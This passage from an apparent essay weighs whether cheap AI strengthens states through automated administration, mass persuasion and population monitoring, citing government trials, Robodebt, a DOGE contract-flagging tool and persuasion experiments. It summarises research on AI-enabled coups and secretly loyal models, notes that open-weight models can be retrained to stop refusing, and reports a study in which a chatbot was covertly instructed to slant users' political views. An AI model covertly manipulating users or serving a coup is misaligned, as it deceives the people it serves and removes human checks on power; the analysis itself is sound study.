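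Novices gain most from AI in one study and lose jobs in another, but the two findings are compatible. If software can bring a beginner up to an adequate standard in two months, it already contains much of what an adequate answer requires, and a somewhat better version may not need the beginner. Experienced agents are safer for now because they handle what the software passes on. Many of them learned to do that by answering simple questions first, so firms that stop hiring beginners may later struggle to find experts. Firms may also run short of good new conversations to train the software on, a risk Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise about top agents who come to rely on its suggestions.

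## Does automating routine administration strengthen governments?

A tax office has no competitors forcing it to pass on the savings from automating paperwork, so it can choose whether to cut its costs, answer letters sooner or audit more people. More audits would give it more power, because a government can tax, license, pay and punish people only as far as it can process their files. A tax on rental income, for example, brings in little if nobody can match landlords to properties. In a 2025 email published by the news site ProPublica, a senior official at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) wrote that the department receives over 2 million disability claims a year and takes 130 days on average to decide one, during which time a veteran may be owed money and not receive it.

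Processing files takes officials, who can refuse, delay or leak. When Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops seized Berlin in March 1920, senior civil servants ignored his orders and the central bank wouldn't release money to him. There was also a general strike, and the coup collapsed within days. In 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax service, a list of hundreds of people who had worked for or given money to President Nixon's election opponent. It wanted him to investigate them, but he locked the list in a safe. Automation could strengthen a government by letting it process more files and by leaving fewer officials able to refuse.

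### Minutes saved in British ministries

Most of the evidence on the first effect is about office work in general. In late 2024, 20,000 British government staff in 12 organisations tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. In a survey, 7,115 users picked a range for the time they thought they had saved, and the average was 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The trial had no comparison group.

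One of the 12 organisations looked more closely and reached a less favourable conclusion. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences, about 70% of which went to volunteers. About 300 people kept a diary of their Copilot use. The evaluators then deducted time spent on output that nobody used and on tasks that people did only because they had Copilot. This cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to about 36 minutes, and the saving on presentations from 48 minutes to zero.

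The department also watched eleven people work, six with Copilot and five without, and scored their accuracy out of 5:

| Task | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12m 37s, accuracy 4 | 41m 34s, accuracy 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7m 30s, accuracy 4.3 | 7m 43s, accuracy 4 |
| Making slides | 10m 47s, accuracy 1.5 | 18m 30s, accuracy 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25m 1s, accuracy 1.5 | 20m 33s, accuracy 2.7 |

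Eleven people are too few to settle anything, but the Excel result is a reason to be cautious about the diaries, in which users reported that Copilot saved them time on data analysis. The evaluation found no robust evidence that the department got more done, though it had collected little data on this. Some users spent the time they saved on training or a lunchtime walk.

The best of the three British studies is the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (January 2026). It compared survey answers from 1,716 users with those of 2,535 staff who didn't have Copilot, allowing for differences in job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. That is about 4% of a working day, so if the 3,549 licence holders spent all the saved time on work, the department would gain the equivalent of roughly 150 extra staff.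 The estimate still relies on self-reports, and keen staff were more likely to get a licence.

None of this shows that the British state can now do more to or for its citizens. The pensions department gave Copilot only to head-office staff, not to the Jobcentre staff who deal with claimants. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better at spreadsheets.

### Reading 50,000 letters for £240

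A tool called Consult does something closer to processing files. The British government holds about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Consult proposes a list of themes for each question, officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns themes to every response.

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested it on a live Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. They work for the government unit that built the tool. Six officials checked its choices, and their corrections served as the right answer. The researchers scored each response with a measure called F1:

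*F1 = 2 × themes in common ÷ (themes the tool chose + themes the official chose)*

If the tool picks A and B and the official picks A, B and C, the score is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. The average was 0.76, and officials changed nothing in 60% of responses. In an earlier test, two human reviewers scored 0.81 when compared with each other. The tool's score is probably a little too high, because the Scottish officials saw its answer before giving their own.

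Makinson and colleagues argue that policy depends more on the ranking of themes than on exact counts, and they call the tool's and the officials' rankings near-identical. But even on the question where the rankings matched best, the tool ranked theme A first, with 318 mentions to theme B's 277, while the officials ranked B first, with 329 to A's 250. A minister who asked for the public's main point would have got a different answer from each. The tool was also poor at detecting points that weren't on its list. Officials marked 793 responses as containing some other theme, and the tool marked 47.

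The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult later sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, or half a penny each. Experts spent 22 hours checking the results. In Scotland, officials typically took 23 seconds per response. At that pace, checking 50,000 would take about 320 hours, so most of the water responses can't have had the same scrutiny.

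The government says that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because it is easier to agree with at least one of two groups than with a particular one. The F1 scores are a better comparison and are also higher for the tool, at 0.79 and 0.82, compared with 0.74 between the groups. Consult seems adequate for finding out roughly what most people wrote, but it is less suited to finding the one respondent who has spotted a flaw in the plan.

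### Do small and poor states gain most?

There is a good case that automating routine administration strengthens governments. A country of 100,000 people needs a customs code, a pension scheme and a companies register, much as a country of 50 million does, but has far fewer taxpayers to fund them. A poor state may have no trained official for a job that a rich one already does well, so it has more to gain from reaching an adequate standard, just as novice support agents improved most with an AI assistant.

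In 2020 Togo wanted to send cash to poor people in rural areas during the pandemic, but it had no register of who was poor. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how software used satellite images to find the poorest areas and mobile phone records to find the poorest people in them. This wrongly excluded 4 to 21% fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government had been considering, but it would have wrongly excluded 9 to 35% more than methods that use a full social register. The system was therefore useful to Togo, but would not be to a country that already has such a register, like Denmark.

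Tax collection can improve with even simpler tools that don't need AI. In *Technology and Tax Capacity* (2022), Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues report a randomised trial in a Ghanaian municipality, where some property tax collectors got a tablet with digital maps to help them find buildings. The collectors with tablets delivered 27% more bills than the others and brought in 103% more revenue.

Both programmes depended on things software can't supply. Togo could pay people because many had phones and mobile money accounts, and people without phones were hard to reach. Ghana's collectors had the legal right to demand the tax. A state whose land records are missing, or whose courts don't enforce debts, will gain less from a model that writes perfect tax demands. I think the case that automation strengthens poor states is strongest for simple payments and property taxes, and weaker for work that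 needs decades of reliable records.

### Wrong decisions that still took effect

A government can exercise power over people with an inadequate system. Australia's Robodebt scheme contained no AI, and its software did the sums correctly but followed a wrong rule. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. According to Information Age, the scheme divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result didn't match what the person had reported.

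Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Their income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme would treat them as having hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. A better model applying the same rule would have produced the same false debts.

Oversight also failed to stop the scheme. Tribunals repeatedly rejected the averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, and officials ignored advice that the scheme might be illegal. The public was criticising it heavily by the end of 2016, but APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that it ran until November 2019. By then 526,000 people had received debt notices, some for overpayments supposedly going back to 2010. The government wrongly recovered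 more than $750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reports, and in 2020 it agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement with the victims. Robodebt probably weakened the state in the end, but for four years it took money from people who didn't owe it.

Software contributed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for their risk of error or fraud, and sent those with high scores to an official. A non-Dutch nationality could raise the score, which the Dutch data protection authority later found discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the officials weren't told why an application had scored highly, so they had little basis for overruling the model.

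But the authority used the model only to choose whom to examine, and it came to suspect many families in other ways, such as by investigating whole childcare agencies. The authority's all-or-nothing reading of a rule ruined these families. Parents who had missed a small contribution could have to repay the whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until 2019. An internal legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, had warned in 2017 that the authority had treated some families unlawfully, and her superiors did nothing. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

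One small American program shows all three kinds of failure. In February 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. On his second day at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a tool that used older OpenAI models to mark contracts as "munchable", meaning the VA could cancel them. In June, ProPublica reported that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

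The models made obvious mistakes. They valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 and the right figures were available in public databases. They also flagged a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts that move patients, although they had extracted no information about it. Lavingia's design made such mistakes more likely because it gave the models only the first 10,000 characters of each contract.

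The instructions were a separate problem. They exempted "direct patient care" but didn't include the context the models needed to judge what care depends on, so the models flagged the internet service. They also flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that VA staff could do the work themselves, although the department had a hiring freeze. ProPublica found that every revision made to the instructions in response to past errors was meant to catch more contracts. A frontier model would have read the prices correctly, but with those instructions it might have recommended many of the same cancellations.

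Lavingia and the VA both say that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it, and Lavingia says staff corrected the wrong values. At least two dozen contracts on the list were cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing machine used in cancer research. It is hard to know how carefully the reviewers looked. Before the tool existed, DOGE had sometimes given staff only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited their response to 255 characters.

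In each case the authority could impose its decision first and leave others to contest it. Others also bore most of the cost of its errors, as with the benefits office, whose break-even cost of an error was much lower than the claimants'. This gives a government a reason to use systems below any threshold its citizens would choose.

### Rulers who need fewer officials

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that seizing or keeping power illegitimately has always required many people to cooperate, and that AI could remove this requirement. If machines do the work of soldiers and civil servants, a leader no longer has to persuade or frighten people into doing it. The paper focuses mainly on advanced AI, which could surpass human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and might be secretly loyal to one person.

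Much of what a ruler wants from a ministry is routine work, such as finding every licence held by an opponent's relatives, stopping their payments, drafting the letters and rejecting the appeals. Current cheap models are adequate for most of this, and monitoring what citizens say would help to choose the targets. A better system helps more with contested tasks, such as planning a coup or breaking into a rival's computers. Arresting people still requires police officers or very capable robots.

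Automating only part of a ministry's work can be enough to let a government carry out illegal orders. Suppose a ministry needs 10,000 officials to carry out an order, but only one in 20 of its staff would obey an illegal one. If software cuts the number needed to 500, the ministry can find enough willing officials among its existing staff. It wouldn't have to dismiss the others quickly. Like a shrinking call centre, it could stop replacing people who leave, while making sure to keep the obedient ones.

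Automating routine administration helps an incumbent far more than an outsider. Central bank officials controlled the money Kapp needed, and a language model wouldn't have given him the right to withdraw it. Nixon was already president. If software had chosen the tax service's audits and the White House could give it instructions, a clerk could have added the names without asking Walters. Software for matching names to tax returns has been adequate for decades, so what matters is who may give it instructions.

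One fair objection is that officials were never a very reliable check. Palmen's warning changed nothing for the Dutch families, and Australian officials kept Robodebt running for years. But ministers backed both schemes, and the courts also backed the Dutch one. A ruler who orders something more blatant, as Kapp did, may meet more resistance.

Software can also leave better evidence than spoken orders do. Lavingia published his code, and a source gave ProPublica the contracts it had flagged, so outsiders could read what he had told the models to do. But they could do so only because Lavingia chose to publish and someone chose to leak. The VA itself disclosed much less. ProPublica later reported that Democrats on the Senate committee overseeing the VA had counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than the department had listed.

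The AI might refuse instead. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models not to help with coups, and governments to avoid relying on a single supplier. Refusals could stop a ruler who depends on a company's hosted model, at least while the company can resist pressure. They offer less protection once an open-weight model is good enough, because anyone with the weights can train the model not to refuse. A ruler also wouldn't lose much by using an older, obedient model for routine paperwork.

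## How much does mass persuasion gain from better models?

In experiments, a better model has only a modest advantage at persuading people in conversation, and perhaps almost none in short written messages. This is true even though persuasion looks like a contested task, since propaganda and campaigning have to convince people, often while someone else argues the opposite. An old model is adequate for a ministry's letters because people have to obey them whether or not they are convinced.

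### Short messages

In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write 720 messages about ten American political issues. They then asked 25,982 American adults how far they agreed with a position on one of the issues. Some had just read a message of 150 to 250 words by a model, others one by a human researcher, and a control group had read nothing.

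A message from a model of average size moved readers 5.8 percentage points towards its position. Larger models did better, but the returns diminished sharply, with each tenfold increase in size adding about 2.9 points. The two frontier models tested, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers.

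Larger models seem to have been more persuasive because they more reliably wrote legible messages that stayed on the issue and argued for the assigned side. Hackenburg and colleagues scored messages on these three criteria. Small models often failed to meet them, and models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 had no persuasive effect. Once the researchers allowed for these scores, size made no reliable difference. Longer messages were no more persuasive, and neither were messages with more emotional or moral language. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo already had perfect scores, so a larger model couldn't score higher.

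This looks like a performance ceiling, though the evidence has gaps. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis, and they didn't train any of the models to persuade, so a model built for propaganda might write better messages. The gains from size also varied by issue, levelling off soon on affirmative action, where messages changed few minds, and continuing for longer on healthcare for veterans.

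All 24 models are now obsolete, which if anything strengthens the case for cheap ones. Small models follow the frontier so closely that, since about 2025, anyone with a top-end gaming graphics card has been able to run a model as capable as those that had perfect scores in 2024. A campaign that wants leaflets or social media posts probably gains little by paying for a better model.

### Conversation

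Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. More than a third of its effect remained a month later.

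In conversation, each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points of persuasion. Larger models added nothing to a written message once it was fully coherent, but in conversation the best-fitting line rises steadily across models that differ more than ten-thousand-fold in training computing. A model trained with 100 times as much computing should be about 3.2 points more persuasive. Nothing in the results suggests that the next hundredfold increase would add less, though the extra computing costs money.

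Other methods gave larger gains for less money. Telling a model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, about as much as a 25-fold increase in training would. Anyone can copy that instruction. Post-training also mattered a lot. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two were probably the same size. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5, which was larger. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

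Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a *reward model*, a program that predicts which reply will change a person's mind most. The chatbot wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers took part in the study, concludes that post-training matters more than scale.

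A small campaign would have trouble reproducing that result. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations in which the researchers had measured how people's opinions changed. Downloading Llama doesn't provide the reward model or the conversation data. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which may deter a charity more than a propagandist.

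Better models are worth most to campaigns that pay a lot to get each person into a conversation. Suppose a conversation with a cheap model costs 1 cent and moves opinion by 10 points, while one with a larger model costs 10 cents and moves it by 11.6. If people are already waiting to talk, the cheap model gives far more persuasion per dollar. If the campaign also spends $1 to find each person, the larger model is the better buy, at $1.10 for 11.6 points against $1.01 for 10. With these figures, the larger model becomes the better buy once finding a person costs more than about 55 cents.

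### Beating champion debaters

In a series of experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, AI beat some of the best human persuaders available. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The people being persuaded weren't told whether they were talking to a human. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion and how much further AI moved it:

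| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They used a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations, but still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

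AI also did better at raising money. People talked about Save the Children with a canvasser or an AI and could then donate some of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6p, compared with a chat about something else. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p.

The main reason seems to be that AI writes more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made 12. Across the groups of humans and models, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were barely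 more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the partner's claims were false.

None of this shows that a frontier model is more persuasive than a commodity one. Commodity models can also produce 300 words in a few seconds, so they have the same speed advantage over a person typing. They may make weaker or more repetitive claims, but the experiments didn't test this, because all six models were leading closed ones. The rules also favoured AI slightly, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so a human couldn't insert a well-prepared paragraph as a campaign worker would.

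Most of the effect had also worn off when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to almost nothing. The effect on donations had disappeared.

### Comparing models with each other

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested models against each other on the minimum wage and on college fees for illegal immigrants. In November 2025, 6,157 people each talked to one of four models or did something unrelated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the share of people on its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The instructions mattered at least as much:

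| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 did better than Claude with the plain instruction but worse than Grok with the other. The margins of error are wide, roughly 5 to 10 points either way, but GPT-4.1 showed the same weakness in an earlier round with 12,988 people. A campaign could therefore lose more by choosing the wrong prompt than the wrong model. The result also qualifies the finding from *The Levers of Political Persuasion* that asking for facts works best, since that study used older models.

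Price wasn't a good predictor of persuasiveness either. In the earlier round, Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, did at least as well as GPT-4.1. All the models in that round beat short videos by human advocates. On college fees, the models moved opinion by an average of 20 points, compared with 13.5 for the video.

General capability may matter more than these results suggest. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong correlation between a model's general capability and its success at changing people's minds on nine controversial topics. The correlation could come from steady gains at every level of capability, or mainly from weak models doing badly, as they did with written messages.

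Chen and colleagues tested only closed models, but an older experiment gives some idea of how open ones compare. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct quiz answers while a partner tried to persuade them to choose the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers went along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and with human partners, who were paid to persuade, 59.9% of the time. The open-weight DeepSeek v3 was about as persuasive as the humans overall and somewhat more persuasive than they were when it argued for wrong answers. But it was tested in a separate study with different quiz takers, so the two models can be compared only roughly.

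Both models also became less persuasive as the quiz went on. Claude started 13 points ahead of the humans and lost about 1 point with each question, mostly when it argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who had caught it doing so trusted it less afterwards, but they didn't become similarly wary of human partners. A propagandist who needs to persuade the same people many times may therefore gain less from AI than a single conversation suggests.

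More recently, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared two models that argued openly about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The closed model Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinion by 0.82 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 moved it by 0.56. The gap is near the limit of what chance could produce. If it is real, Claude was almost 50% more persuasive, a bigger advantage than the slope in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* predicts for a single tenfold increase in computing. Still, DeepSeek's effect was large by the standards of political persuasion.

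### When nobody has asked to talk politics

All these experiments guarantee that the conversation takes place. Velez and colleagues tested what happens without that guarantee. They built a chatbot app much like ChatGPT and recruited American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they divided 3,160 users into groups. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the user's view of basic income whenever a chance arose, but only in passing and at most once per session.

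After eight weeks, this had moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. A finer measure that combined three questions did detect a tiny effect. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved support by 21 points.

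The covert version had so little effect partly because basic income rarely came up. The researchers had chosen the topic because it fits into conversations about jobs and money, and they paid users to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of users still never saw basic income mentioned. The chatbot brought it up in only 3.4% of conversations.

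Even among people who saw an argument, the estimated effect was about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. The passages that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 from the chatbot that argued openly. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many openings didn't change their minds any more than the rest.

A better model wouldn't have solved the main problem, because it can't make people ask about basic income. A model that was 50% more persuasive would raise the effect from 1 point to 1.5. A company could tell its chatbot to raise the subject more often, but users would be more likely to notice. They rated even the restrained version as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus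 treatments, and the New York Times soon covered it.

Basic income was probably an easy case, because few Americans have firm views on it. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company that trained its model to slant many answers, or to draw on biased sources, might achieve more. An effect of 1 point could decide a close election if it were real and the chatbot had enough users.

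### From the laboratory to real campaigns

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* similarly argues that a popular online post often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as a typical one, but a persuasive message is rarely even ten times as persuasive as an average one. A post that moves 100,000 readers by 1 point changes more opinion overall than one that moves 1,000 readers by 5 points.

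Documented propaganda operations fit this pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues noted in their study of written messages that OpenAI has confirmed that several state actors used its models to run covert influence operations. Anyone could use these same models. OpenAI said in May 2024 that the five operations it had recently disrupted didn't seem to have gained meaningfully more engagement or reach from using them. The operators could produce more text in more languages, but few people were reading it.

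Since then, campaigns and covert operations have reportedly begun to use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. These conversations are closer to what worked in the experiments. American campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, so they have a way to reach people. But people can ignore a text, while the volunteers in the debating experiments stayed for a median of 14 minutes.

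If one text recipient in 50 has a full conversation, and AI shifts that person's opinion by 13 points, as it did in those experiments, the average opinion of all recipients shifts by about a quarter of a point. A model trained with ten times as much computing power would add another 0.03 points, while doubling the number of people who reply would add about eight times as much. These gains may cancel out if a rival campaign also uses AI.

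A frontier model gives a mass campaign only a small advantage over an adequate model, at least while few people choose to talk to either. That could change if people start to rely on chatbots for political advice. In late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote, according to figures from Anthropic that Velez and colleagues cite.

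### State media in the training data

A government can also influence what chatbots say without running an AI system of its own. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, and state media publish a lot of free text online. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this effect in *State media control influences large language models* (2026), mainly by studying China.

One study collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese authorities, and another 199,000 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. It then searched the Chinese part of a large public collection of training text for documents that shared long passages with these articles. About 3.1 million documents did, or 1.64% of the total, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only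 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of them in the training text.

Commercial developers don't publish their training data, but they apparently trained their models on the same material. Given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, the models completed it correctly 3 to 10% of the time.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving Llama 2, an open model from Meta, extra training. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases. Other Chinese news and ordinary web text had weaker effects. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it described China as a democratic country.

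Commercial models show the expected pattern. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language and had people judge them blind. The judges found the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. When the questions weren't about China, they picked that answer about half the time. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, models' answers about a government also tended to be more favourable in the country's own language if its press was less free.

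The comparison between countries is only a correlation, and people who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China's government for other reasons. The experiment with Llama is the best reason to think that state media play a part, but nobody outside the companies knows how closely it resembles commercial training. Waight and colleagues also measured models' answers, not whether users believe them. But these users have raised the subject themselves, unlike the covert chatbot's audience, and the answer they see doesn't look like propaganda.

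Better models don't seem less susceptible to this influence. In Chinese, Claude Opus favoured China more often than the smaller Claude Sonnet (88% against 69%), and GPT-4o more often than GPT-3.5. Newer models tended to be more favourable still, according to *state media llm*, an update on the website of Solomon Messing, one of the researchers. A government gains this influence by controlling the press and publishing without charging readers. An exiled newspaper with an equally good model can't match that volume of text, and if it needs subscribers, it may have to put its articles behind a paywall, where fewer developers will collect them.

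Cheap models may add to the effect. Messing ranked nine current models by how favourable they were to China, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, came first in both Chinese and English. A school that uses it to save money in history lessons has more reason to check for this bias than a shop that uses it to answer questions about parcels, where it may never be noticed.

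## Can cheap AI monitor what a whole population says and does?

Unlike propaganda, monitoring doesn't depend on people paying attention to it. Its main limit has been staff, because somebody had to read the letters and watch the screens. Schneier (2026) argues in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* that AI now enables mass spying in the way that computers and networks enabled mass surveillance. Roughly speaking, a network can record whom everyone phoned, but until recently only a person could listen to the calls and report what they said.

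Monitoring a whole population is a form of triage. The state, or a company working for it, first collects messages, calls or images. Software transcribes the speech and describes the images in text. A model scores each item by how likely it is to matter, and people review the items with the highest scores. Someone then acts on the results, perhaps by deleting a post or sending police to a person's home. Cheap AI can transcribe, describe and score, and it can reduce how much people have to review. It doesn't give a state access to messages it couldn't collect before, and the state still needs people to make arrests.

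Governments already collect a lot of information that nobody reads. The US Treasury's financial crime unit receives about 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them, according to the Complex Systems podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. If a report averages 2,000 tokens, a model that costs 30 cents per million tokens could process a year's reports for about $2,400.

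### From lists of words to written instructions

Chinese censors have traditionally used software that blocks any post containing a listed term, such as "Tiananmen massacre". A list costs almost nothing to run, but it misses criticism that doesn't use the listed terms. A language model can instead follow an ordinary-language description of what to look for.

TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* describes a database that a security researcher found on an unsecured server belonging to the Chinese technology company Baidu. It held 133,000 pieces of content, the latest from December 2024. They included a business owner's complaint about police extorting entrepreneurs, a description of run-down towns where only old people and children remain, and an anecdote about fleeting power that used the idiom "When the tree falls, the monkeys scatter". A list of banned words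 would miss the anecdote unless it included ordinary words such as "monkeys".

Each item came with the same instruction, which the research group China Media Project has published. The instruction was for a model to act as "a meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and put the article into one of 38 categories. Military matters, social developments and current affairs had the highest priority, and other categories included sport and culture. When given the instruction, Baidu's public chatbot returned one of the categories in a form that other software could read, so an ordinary chatbot of 2025 could do the sorting.

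The leak doesn't show how accurate the system was, because the articles were still waiting for labels. Nobody knows who built it, since many kinds of organisations keep data on Baidu's servers. Sorting by topic also puts a bulletin about goodwill between Indian and Chinese soldiers in the same military category as an article that embarrasses the army, so a person or another model still has to tell them apart.

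Monitoring is much easier for a small agency to set up when the software can follow written instructions. An agency that wanted software to recognise complaints about a new tax once had to collect and label thousands of examples. Now an official can describe the complaints in a sentence and test the software the same afternoon.

### The arithmetic of rare targets

Suppose the people of a country send 100 million messages a day, and 1,000 of them matter to the police. A filter catches 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That sounds accurate, but it produces 900 real finds among a million false alarms. If one person can review 500 messages a day, the police need about 2,000 reviewers, each of whom will see a message that matters about once every two days. The work shrinks quickly as false alarms become rarer:

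| False-alarm rate | Messages flagged per day | Share of flags that matter | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,900 | 0.09% | 2,002 |
| 0.1% | 100,900 | 0.9% | 202 |
| 0.01% | 10,900 | 8% | 22 |

These reviewers never take a day off, so a real police force would need more.

The value of a better filter depends on reviewers' wages. *The party's AI*, a 2025 study by Ryan, Allen and colleagues for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that most of 100 Chinese job advertisements for content reviewers offered $420 to $840 a month. At that pay, 2,000 reviewers cost $10 million to $20 million a year. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% saves about nine tenths of that, but a further cut to 0.01% saves less than $2 million more. In a country where reviewers earn $5,000 a month, the first improvement would save $108 million a year and the second nearly $11 million,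 so a richer state has reason to keep paying for better models after a poorer one has stopped.

The police can instead have a cheap model read all 100 million messages and pass only the million it flags to the better model. If the better model keeps 90% of the real finds and dismisses 90% of the false alarms, 810 real finds remain among 100,000 false alarms, which about 200 reviewers can handle. The two models will probably make some of the same mistakes, which would make the result worse. But the cheap model can raise many false alarms, as long as it rarely misses a message that matters.

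A state that doesn't mind accusing innocent people needs fewer reviewers, or none. If a platform deletes every message the filter flags, at the 1% rate it deletes a million messages a day, and more than 99.9% of those deletions are mistakes. The mistakes do the platform little harm because Chinese users have no formal way to appeal.

Even a state like that can't arrest a million people a day, but it can give the software's output more weight than it deserves. In Xinjiang, where China has detained Uyghurs on a large scale, early versions of a policing system wrongly classed some people as high risk. Ryan and colleagues note that police had orders to follow the system without question. In Shanghai, a prosecutor who wants to drop a case the software recommends prosecuting has to explain why and complete an approval form. Human review of this kind won't catch many false alarms, because agreeing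 with the software is so much easier. As with Robodebt, the people harmed by the errors have no say in how many are acceptable.

### What it costs to read everything

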